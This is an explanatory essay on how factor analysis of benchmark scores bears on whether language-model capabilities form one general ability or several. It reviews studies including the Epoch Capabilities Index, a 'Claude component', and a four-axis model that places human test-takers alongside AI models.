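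But the first period lasted about twice as long as the second. A shorter period gives scores less time to rise together, so PC1 would probably have shrunk even if models had not specialised. With seven models in each group, a few unusual models could also account for much of the drop. In a further analysis of four models released after September 2024, PC1 explained 64% of the variance on four benchmarks, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test.

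Krakauer also sees specialisation in the correlations that remain between tests after removing PC1 from each score. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24. Much of this negative correlation is a mathematical result of removing PC1. When all tests have nearly equal weights in PC1, as they did here, the remainders of each model's scores must add up to almost zero, so if one is positive, others must be negative. For five tests with equally large remainders, the average correlation must be −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found.

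After accounting for that average, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated positively, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had a correlation of −0.80. Some models may therefore be relatively better at hard reasoning and others at more routine problems. That difference accounts for about 7% of the total variance.

The paper is also inconsistent about its basic evidence. One passage reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks have only 15 pairs, and 28 matches the number of pairs in a different set of eight. Among the six, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro correlated at just 0.04, so the positive manifold (the pattern of all correlations being positive) barely held. The correction for release date is a useful demonstration, but the evidence for a decline is weak.

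### What a large first factor shows

A large first factor shows that benchmark scores are correlated, and therefore redundant, across a particular set of models. A developer can use this to estimate a missing score or drop questions that add little, as Kipnis and colleagues did.

A dominant factor doesn't show that models have one underlying ability, or that compute produces it, because such a factor would also appear in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers improve each ability separately. It also doesn't show that scores will keep rising together. If developers stopped working on one ability, that ability could stall while the others continued to improve, and a factor fitted to older models wouldn't predict this.

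A stronger test would compare models released at about the same time and trained with similar compute. If their scores on different benchmarks still correlated strongly, release date and compute could not be the main reasons for the correlation. Other causes that improve many abilities at once, such as better training data, could still explain it.

### Rules for how many factors to keep

Every table of scores has as many components as tests, or nearly as many, so a researcher needs a rule for deciding which components matter. The usual rules rely on eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each component captures. When each test's scores are scaled to have a variance of 1, a component with an eigenvalue of 3 captures as much variance as three tests.

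Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component explains more variance than a single test does. But chance correlations also produce eigenvalues above 1, especially when there are few models. Parallel analysis corrects for this. The researcher shuffles each column of scores many times, which destroys any real correlation, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled tables.

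Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis can disagree about the same data. In Krakauer's analysis of nine models on six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep two factors, but parallel analysis, with a threshold of 1.92, kept one.

Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and also required the factors to capture 85% of the variance. Both criteria tend to keep many factors when there are 44 tasks and only 60 models. In a table of random numbers that size, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1. A real table has fewer spurious factors, because the strong factors leave less variance for noise, but parallel analysis might well have kept fewer than eight factors.

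Some of their eight factors are much weaker than others. The first reflects everyday language understanding and has loadings above 0.8 on six tasks, including spotting paraphrases and judging whether a film review is positive. The factor they call social and ethical judgement has no loading above 0.38. A squared loading is the share of a task's variance that the factor explains, so this factor explains at most 14% of the variance in any task on which it loads positively.

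Maimon and colleagues tested whether the factors were stable. When they removed a random 30% of the models, all eight factors reappeared with little change, and removing one task at a time changed them even less. When they used only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared. These checks show that the results don't depend on a few models or tasks. They are weaker evidence that eight is the right number, because a factor can be stable and still explain little of the variation in scores.

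When Maimon and colleagues fitted eight factors to 48 earlier models and applied them to later ones, the average squared error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. They conclude that newer models mostly improved along existing dimensions, but an error three or four times as large seems at least as consistent with some abilities having changed in ways the factors miss.

Either eight factors or one general factor can also describe the same data. Factor analysis determines the space the factors span but not the direction of the axes within it. Researchers often rotate the axes so that each factor has high loadings on a few tasks and low loadings on the rest. Maimon and colleagues recommend this because it makes the factors easier to interpret. But rotation also spreads the variance of a dominant general factor over several narrower ones, so a rotated solution with eight skills isn't evidence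 against a general factor.

### Which benchmarks, and how many models

Factor analysis can only find abilities that the benchmarks measure. If only one benchmark requires an ability, the analysis treats that ability as noise specific to the test. Adding several similar benchmarks can make it appear as a factor. Maimon and colleagues included eight tasks on reading or summarising documents, and all eight had high loadings on the same factor. The analysis could not have found that factor if the table had included only one of those tasks.

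Haznitrama and colleagues selected ten benchmarks that had scores for more than 100 models, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Parallel analysis kept one factor, and all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on it. With 156 models, this is one of the better-supported results in the table. But developers are most likely to work on widely reported benchmarks at the same time, so the selection may favour a general factor. Epoch AI's first component, from a wider collection of benchmarks, captures only about half the variance.

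To look for abilities that the usual benchmarks miss, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests from human neuropsychology:

- **Raven's matrices:** the model works out the missing piece in a three-by-three grid of patterns.
- **Spatial working memory:** the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses points for searching where a token can't be.
- **Wisconsin card sorting:** the model infers a sorting rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning.

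The models could see all their previous moves, so the second and third tests measured how well they used information more than whether they could remember it. The ten models tested, all from 2025, generally did better with text than with images. People did the opposite on Raven's matrices, getting about 81% correct on the pictures and 43% to 44% on the text versions. In one version of the memory test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the image came with a text description that added no new information.

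Models' average scores on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, so the two sets of tests ranked models in much the same order. The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, correlating at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles.

That would be good evidence for a separate visual reasoning ability if it held in a larger sample, but the correlation with ARC-AGI-2 is based on six models and has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.99. Even with all ten models, an observed correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7. The other two tests correlated more weakly with the benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues had chosen as their closest matches (0.43 and 0.24), and neither correlation was statistically significant.

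### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using answers to individual questions from thousands of language models. Their data came from the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH, BBH, IFEval (following precise instructions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). They repeatedly drew a small sample of questions from each benchmark and fitted the same six statistical models to it.

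This was confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify a structure in advance and test how well it reproduces the correlations. The table gives two measures of success. The comparative fit index, which Kearns also used, measures how well the model reproduces the correlations between questions. The prediction score measures how well the model separates correct from incorrect answers in held-out data. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

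| Structure | What it assumes | Fit index | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| General factor | One ability for every question | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.80 | 0.73 |
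| Bifactor | A general ability plus an unrelated one per benchmark | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but benchmark abilities can correlate | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The independent model fits the correlations very poorly because it implies that success on one benchmark is unrelated to success on another. Yet it predicts held-out answers about as well as the bifactor model. This makes sense if an AI model's other answers on MATH are enough to predict its held-out answers on that benchmark. Such predictions don't require a general factor, so they are a poor test for one.

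The correlated bifactor model fit best, and the difference between it and the ordinary bifactor model was statistically significant in every sample of questions. Hardy and colleagues still preferred the ordinary version because it is simpler and predicts better. They attribute the correlated models' poor predictions to overfitting. Overfitting seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the correlated-factors model adds only 15 correlations to the independent-factors model and the data covered thousands of AI models. An estimation problem seems at least as likely.

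The bifactor model's advantage over a single general factor is also smaller than it looks, because nearly half of it comes from the model's flexibility rather than from real differences between benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues refitted the model after shuffling the questions between benchmarks, so that each "benchmark" became a random mixture. The fit index fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, still above the general factor's 0.76.

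None of the six structures reached 0.95, the threshold for an excellent fit. One reason is that they all assume a model's answers to two questions are unrelated once its abilities are known. Hardy and colleagues tested this assumption and found pairs of questions that remained linked under every structure. A shared format can create such links, because a model that often puts its answers in the wrong format will fail many questions together, whatever they are about. This pattern can look like an ability in a factor analysis. In human data, bifactor models tend to absorb such links and exaggerate the general factor.

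Like Kearns and Cai and colleagues, Hardy and colleagues related the factors to model size. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the factor specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52. The other five specific factors changed by 0.13 or less. Larger models therefore did better at following instructions mainly because they were better in general. Instruction tuning had a much more targeted effect. It went with a gain of 1.82 on the factor specific to IFEval and a less reliable loss of 1.03 on the one specific to MuSR.

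### Thousands of entries, far fewer independent models

Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so a leaderboard with 4,000 entries has fewer than 4,000 independent models. Suppose that half the entries come from one base model and half from another, and that the versions of each differ very little. The scores then form two clusters. Any two tests on which the same base model is ahead will correlate strongly, even if the tests have nothing else in common. Adding another thousand versions makes the correlation look more precise without adding much evidence.

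Hardy and colleagues measured part of this problem by recording who submitted each model. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks explained 43% of the variance in scores, the contributor about 9%, the model's architecture 4%, and the type of tuning and deployment 2%. "Contributor" here means the Hugging Face account combined with whether the model and its base were still available.

A contributor's identity is a proxy for other things, such as training data, methods and computing budget. After Hardy and colleagues accounted for model size and type of tuning, contributor identity explained only 3% of the variance in estimated abilities. Much of the apparent difference between contributors may therefore have come from the size and tuning of the models they submitted.

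These corrections matter most at the top of the leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the corrected general factor, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% did. A general factor can therefore separate strong models from weak ones without reliably showing which of the leading models is best.

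## The Epoch Capabilities Index and what it leaves unexplained

The Hugging Face leaderboard covered only open models, with six benchmarks in each version. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also covers the closed models that lead the field, and it puts models released since early 2023 on one scale. The index is based on a logistic formula from Ho and colleagues. The formula fits well, which is good evidence that benchmark scores correlate. It is much less clear why they correlate, and the way Epoch AI builds the index makes it unsuitable for testing whether abilities improve at equal rates.

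### How overlapping models link benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats each benchmark as a single question in the item response theory (IRT) formula, so a model's expected score depends on the gap between its ECI and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by the benchmark's slope. The fit uses only scores, and it estimates every model's capability together with every benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date or compute, so if the index rises with either, the rise is an empirical finding.

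Models that have taken more than one test link easy benchmarks to hard ones. These percentage scores and index values come from an early version of the index that Epoch AI published:

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (OTIS Mock AIME) | Expert maths (FrontierMath) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17 | – | – | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82 | 3 | – | 116 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91 | 7 | – | 126 |
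| o3-mini (high) | – | 77 | 11 | 140 |
| GPT-5 (high) | – | 91 | 27 | 150 |

All five models here can be placed on one scale, even though Llama-2-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini took both GSM8K and Mock AIME, while o3-mini and GPT-5 took both Mock AIME and FrontierMath. Their scores show how much harder Mock AIME is than GSM8K, and FrontierMath than Mock AIME, which is enough to place the models.

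Some links are weak because scores near 0% or 100%, such as 3% and 7%, show little about how far apart two models are. In the full data, other benchmarks help bridge such gaps. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for differences in how benchmarks are scored. It then uses all of that model's scores, including those outside the range. Ho and colleagues required only that a model have at least four scores, of any size.

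Ho and colleagues also point out a drawback of treating a benchmark as one question. Splitting it into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the underlying answers were the same. The researchers accepted this because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The 20-point gap between the two models is therefore true by definition, and it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable. Anthropic's internal version of the index, AECI, has its own scale.

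Since Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method in November 2026, the fit has produced a range of plausible values for each parameter. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by definition, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Older models can have wide intervals. Epoch AI's table lists LLaMA-7B at 96, with a 90% interval from 86 to 103. Claude Fable 5 is at 162.5 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, but each has an interval more than five points wide, so the index is a poor guide to which is better.

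### From an index value to a score

For example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying by the slope gives 0.97, and the logistic function converts this to an expected score of 72%.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of 0.08, so the same model's expected score is 59%. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 13 index points for ARC-AGI and about 35 for WeirdML. A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well but soon saturates.

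These are averages, and individual models can be far from them. In the data behind the early version of the index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with its largest reasoning budget) and GPT-5 nano (at its medium setting) both had an ECI of 139.2, but Claude scored 58% on Mock AIME and GPT-5 nano scored 74%. Epoch AI's charts show a 90% band around each curve, but the band covers uncertainty about the average, not the range in which 90% of models should fall.

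Epoch AI acknowledges that specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from 2023, has about the same ECI as LLaMA-7B, so a company choosing a programming assistant would learn very little from comparing their scores.

### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues' fit explains 86% of the variance in scores, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. The 86% makes the fit look better than it is, because it includes the differences between easy and hard benchmarks. A formula could account for much of it just by predicting high scores on HellaSwag and low ones on FrontierMath.

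A stricter test is how well the capability number separates models on the same benchmark. On this test, the formula explains an average of 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. That is still a good fit for one number per model, but some of the agreement comes from the method, because the number was estimated from the same scores.

The capability score also predicts performance on a measure outside the index. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating the score to METR's time horizons for software tasks, using about 60% of the models. On the rest, the score explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median was 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise. SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, did worse than guessing the average for every model. Oddly, the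 general index predicted performance on software tasks better than this software benchmark did, though small samples may be part of the reason.

Simple correlations suggest the same thing. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, which depend only on the order of the models, so saturation distorts them less. The median was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (15, according to its description of the method). When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. One passage of the analysis swaps these two figures, but Epoch AI's newsletter gives them as they are here, and only this version fits the conclusion that correlations across categories are "nearly as high" as those within them.

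If maths and coding were largely separate abilities, the gap between 0.79 and 0.68 would probably be bigger. But some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, too few for even a rank correlation of 0.9 to be statistically significant on a two-sided test. The range of release dates also affects the correlations. The METR data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could much more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

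The index itself had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks. This would be stronger evidence if those benchmarks were not among its inputs. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, so at least one benchmark ranks models quite differently from the index.

### What is left over: the Claude component

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used principal component analysis to look for structure beyond the general dimension. The first component (PC1) captured about half the variance. This is lower than 86% partly because the analysis first subtracts each benchmark's average, so predicting that hard tests have low scores doesn't count as explaining variance. The PC1 weights that Burnham lists are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

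The second component was only just larger than components of random data, and the rest were no larger than noise. These are its main weights:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
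| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model with a high "Claudiness" value is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced maths, than you would expect from its general capability. The name comes from the five models with the highest values, which were all Claude models.

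The five models with the lowest values on this component were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini. These two are far apart in general capability, so the component seems to reflect who built a model more than how capable it is.

Missing data make the result harder to trust. Principal component analysis requires a complete table of scores, and Ho and colleagues' table, which comes from essentially the same source as Burnham's, is about four-fifths empty. Burnham kept only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For models tested at several reasoning settings, he took the best score. He then converted scores to logits and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

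Going by the release dates in Ho and colleagues' list, about 23 benchmarks would pass the first filter. A model with exactly eight scores would then have estimates for about two-thirds of its row. A Claude model with no OSWorld score would get the average score of the models most similar to it, which would often be other Claude models. This can turn one real observation about Claude into several, which would exaggerate a Claude component. Filling gaps from similar models also removes noise, so it could enlarge PC1. It could equally hide a real difference, since a model that is unusually good at a task it was never tested on would get an ordinary score.

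*A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks*, another analysis of Epoch AI's data, shows that filling in missing scores can seriously distort the results. It first replaced every missing score with an average, and the benchmarks then grouped by when they came out and which models had scores on them, largely regardless of what they tested. Burnham's method is more careful, but the agentic benchmarks that define the second component are also fairly new, so it may have a milder version of the same problem.

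The clustering analysis then compared each pair of benchmarks using only models tested on both, and found four groups. One group combined software engineering and professional work with chess puzzles. Many pairs had few models in common, and the groups changed with the clustering method, so the groups are weak evidence about which abilities belong together.

Better evidence that Claude models have a distinctive profile comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared actual scores with the formula's predictions. This comparison doesn't require filling gaps in the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The borderline significance of Burnham's component is therefore not a strong reason to dismiss the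 pattern.

### One ability or many investments

Burnham's essay describes a "deep" world with a single underlying ability and a "contingent" world with many separate abilities, and both have precedents. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict fairly unfiltered web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for.

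A toy model shows why benchmark scores have trouble telling these worlds apart. Suppose that abilities are completely separate, and that each one grows with the logarithm of what a developer spends on it:

ability = log(total budget × share spent on that ability)

This equals log(total budget) + log(share). The first term is the same for every ability, so it acts as a general factor. If developer A spends 100 each on coding and maths, both abilities are 2 (using base-10 logarithms). If B spends 1,000 on each, both are 3. The coding and maths scores are perfectly correlated, even though work on one does not improve the other.

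Suppose developer C has the same total budget as B but spends 1,600 on coding and 400 on maths. C's abilities are then about 3.2 and 2.6. The general factor still separates A from the other two, and a smaller second component separates C from B. Burnham found roughly this pattern. It could also arise in a deep world if one ability accounts for most of the performance and developers make small adjustments around it.

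Burnham considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if all capabilities improved together. But RL on those data could still generalise well to other tasks, in which case the spending would be weak evidence too.

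Ho and colleagues ran a test for benchmark gaming that also bears on this. They sorted benchmarks from 2024 onwards by whether any of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score, then estimated model capabilities separately from nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks. If developers improved only what they advertised, models should have looked much better on the reported benchmarks. The difference was 0.12 units on their original scale, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier, and was not statistically significant.

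That result fits the deep world somewhat better. But the unreported benchmarks include tests of reasoning, writing and machine-learning code, which developers have good commercial reasons to work on anyway. A developer who pays for general coding data will do better on a coding benchmark whether or not the launch announcement mentions that benchmark.

Burnham proposes a more demanding test: find a benchmark of something unusual that has not leaked into training data, and check whether scores on it follow general capability. They should in the deep world, but in the contingent world a generally better model should have little advantage because nobody has invested in that ability.

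Outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. A task that looks obscure to a person might have been in a commercial training set for a year. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, a search through well-known benchmarks would turn up too many apparent failures to generalise.

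The answer affects how progress might end. Burnham sees no obvious limit to improving everything at once, given enough data and compute. In the contingent world, however, developers would have to pay for each gain, so broad progress would depend on continued investment.

### Why the domain indices cannot compare rates

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering, maths and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to compare long-term trends, which testing the equal-rates claim would require.

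To build the maths index, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from its maths scores alone. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the general index. Every domain index therefore rises by 20 points between those two models, however much the underlying ability changed.

The problem would remain even without the rescaling, because the slopes already absorb differences in rates. Suppose that the general index rises by 10 points over some period. On a maths benchmark, the logit of the average score rises by 0.8, and on a coding benchmark it rises by 1.6. The general fit will give the benchmarks slopes of about 0.08 and 0.16. To get the capability gain in each domain, the formula divides the change in the logit by the slope:

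Maths: 0.8 / 0.08 = 10

Coding: 1.6 / 0.16 = 10

Coding scores rose twice as fast in logits as scores in the other domain, yet both domain indices gain 10 points. Readers can't recover the rates from the slopes either, because a benchmark also has a steep slope if its questions are about equally hard. Models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them quite suddenly. ARC-AGI's slope is more than twice WeirdML's, but that doesn't show that models are improving more than twice as fast at solving visual puzzles as at writing machine-learning code.

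The domain indices can show a model's relative strengths. If a model has a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155, it does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. The comparison is with other language models and doesn't reflect how hard people find the tasks. A model gets a domain index only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain. The cybersecurity index draws on 34 extra benchmarks, because the general index includes almost none on that subject.

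In May 2026, Claude models still had the profile that Burnham had described, at least for software and maths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that their software index had been above their general index in most generations, including recent ones. Their maths index had been below the general index, but the gap may be closing. It was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, smaller than for earlier models. If the narrowing is real, being good at software did not make weakness in maths inevitable. The smaller gap alone doesn't show whether Anthropic invested more in maths or its general improvements improved maths too.

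Even the general index depends on choices that affect how fast capabilities appear to improve. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this linearity comes mostly from assuming that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 88% to 98% is as big a gain as going from 50% to 88%. If scores instead rose in a straight line until they reached 100%, the first gain would count for about a quarter of the second. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, and it fitted as well as the logistic curve.

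A larger problem, according to the essay, is that benchmark designers target whatever separates current models. Many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. A given gain on the index may therefore represent different abilities in 2023 and 2026, which makes the index's faster rise since 2024 harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues found that dropping random sets of benchmarks barely changed the average rate of progress. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on a few tests, but dropping benchmarks at random doesn't remove the shift towards reasoning benchmarks.

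A later extension of the index replaces the single capability with four skill axes, so it can at least represent models that are strong in one area and weak in another.

### More compute or better software

The index can be set against training compute, which gives a partial test of the compute claim. Ho and colleagues used this equation:

capability = k · log(compute) + b

Here k is the gain per unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and b is software quality. Fitting one line to all models would count some of the gains from software as gains from compute, so Ho and colleagues estimated k within model families.

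Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta, with four models each. The values of k were 0.18 for the first LLaMA models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, for an average of 0.168. At that average, tenfold more compute would add about 0.39 units of capability, or roughly nine points on the current index scale.

With k fixed, Ho and colleagues calculated b for each model and found that it rose by about 0.3 units a year among frontier models. Total progress was 0.55 units a year, so on this estimate slightly more than half of it would have happened without any increase in training compute. Put another way, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year:

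exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Software's contribution is very uncertain. Its plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which is anywhere from less than a fifth of total progress to nearly all of it. The plausible range for the yearly fall in required compute is 1-fold (no fall) to 50-fold.

Most of this comes from k. The lower k is, the less improvement the equation attributes to compute and the more it attributes to software. With the Llama 3.1 value, the compute needed falls about 20-fold a year, compared with fourfold for Llama 2. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. When they ignored model families and fitted one line to every model with a compute estimate, k rose to 0.22 and the yearly improvement fell to 2.7-fold. They expected this method to overstate compute's contribution.

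They also looked directly for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The estimated efficiency gains ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. Individual comparisons can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of more than 200 million-fold.

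The split is evidence against the strongest form of the compute claim, that training compute alone determines general capability, but it can't show whether compute or software contributed more. The split also depends on the assumption that better software helps equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues didn't have the data to check. In their data, all the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 are reasoning models, but the Llama models used to determine k are not.

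"Software" is a loose label for b, which includes everything that training compute doesn't explain. b rises if a developer finds a more efficient training algorithm, buys better coding data, or lets the model reason for longer before it answers. A more efficient algorithm might improve every ability at once, but better coding data could easily improve coding and little else.

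## Adding human test-takers: a model with four skill axes

A single capability scale stops working when it includes people as well as models. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a March 2026 paper from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives crowd workers' score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as 77%. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test where guessing gives 25%, people with or working towards PhDs in fields other than the one being tested score 22%. Many language models have shown the opposite pattern. In 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, reported that the best models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set on which the average person gets about 60%. The same generation of models scored far above 22% on GPQA Diamond.

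No one-dimensional ordering can hold both facts. In the logistic formula behind Epoch AI's index, every benchmark has a positive slope, so whoever is expected to score higher on a benchmark must have the higher ability. If θ_H is a person's ability and θ_M is a model's, the two benchmarks require:

ARC-AGI-2: θ_H > θ_M

GPQA Diamond: θ_M > θ_H

Changing the difficulties or slopes doesn't help. Noise could explain a small reversal, but not gaps this large in both directions.

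This is weaker evidence against a shared factor among models than it seems. If every model's puzzle ability equaled its science ability minus 3, one number would still describe each model exactly, because either ability would determine the other. A second number would be needed only to describe people, whose abilities don't follow the same relationship.

### People on a single scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first treated groups of people as extra models in Ho and colleagues' one-dimensional framework. With all 38 benchmarks included, average humans scored higher than PhD-level experts. The framework rates puzzles as hard because models do poorly on them, so average humans got a lot of credit for solving them, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests.

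Much of that anomaly came from missing data. When the lab assumed that experts would get 100% on tests where average humans got over 90%, most expert groups ranked above average humans again. But real scores for both people and models support the reversal between them.

For its main analysis, the lab dropped eight benchmarks that are easy for people. Average humans then scored 0.55, skilled people outside their field 1.54, and experts 2.54, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lab got this sensible ordering by removing most of the evidence against a single scale. The top performers' rating of 4.53 was based on only two scores, one from a leading player at identifying where photographs were taken and one from a three-time mathematical olympiad gold medallist on competition maths. The lab's forecast that models would reach this level around October 2027 therefore depends on very little human data.

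### Four abilities for each test-taker

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single ability with four. In outline, the formula is:

expected score = g + (1 − g) · logistic(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities. The loadings, a₁ to a₄, set how much each ability counts on a benchmark, and none can be negative. The difficulty b is the threshold that the weighted sum of abilities has to exceed, and g is the score expected from guessing (0.25 on a test with four options).

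Two abilities are enough to remove the contradiction. In this invented example, each test draws on one ability with a loading of 1, both difficulties are 0, and the science test has four options:

| Test-taker | Puzzle ability | Science ability | Puzzle score | Science score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.5 | −3 | 82% | 29% |
| Model | −1.5 | 2 | 18% | 91% |

Because the formula adds the abilities up, a strong one can make up for a weak one. Take a test with loadings of 1 on two abilities, a difficulty of 2 and no guessing. A person with abilities of 3 and 0 has an expected score of 73%, the same as a second person with 1.5 and 1.5. The alternative is to require both abilities by multiplying two separate curves, one for each ability. With a difficulty of 1 on each curve, the first person would get 24% and the second 39%.

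The second version seems more realistic for a task such as operating a computer, where working out the right step is little use to a model that can't find the button. The lab tried it, but the fit did not converge. A mixture of the two versions converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. These problems are a practical reason to add the abilities up, but they don't show that the abilities compensate for each other.

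The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that draw on it most purely:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models in late August 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans, below experts | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA science subsets, WMDP biology and chemistry, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already passed |
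| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | Level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, AI2's ARC | Not tested | None |

WMDP tests knowledge relevant to dangerous weapons, and the agentic benchmarks involve long tasks. AI2's ARC is a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI. The crossing dates come from a straight-line projection of each axis's recent rate of progress, measured over a year and a half.

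The result on the scientific axis reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. Experts scored 43% on the chemistry part of WMDP, and the best model scored 81%. Every model since 2023 is above all the human groups on this axis, but few people would conclude that the models of 2023 were better scientists than PhD chemists.

### How much better four axes predict

The lab compared its models by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit. For each model, it added up the log of the probability density the model assigned to each left-out score. The four-axis model's total was about 1,000 higher than the one-axis model's, with a standard error of 33.

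That gain is too large to come mainly from the human groups, which contributed only about 50 scores, so the abilities of AI models probably differ in more than one way. But the test is fairly easy because the lab entered the same model at different reasoning settings as separate test-takers. The fit could often predict a left-out score from a near-identical model's score on the same benchmark.

The evidence for exactly four axes is much weaker. The three-axis model did worse than the four-axis model by 191, but it still achieved about four-fifths of the four-axis model's improvement over the one-axis model. The lab's published comparison doesn't include models with two or five axes.

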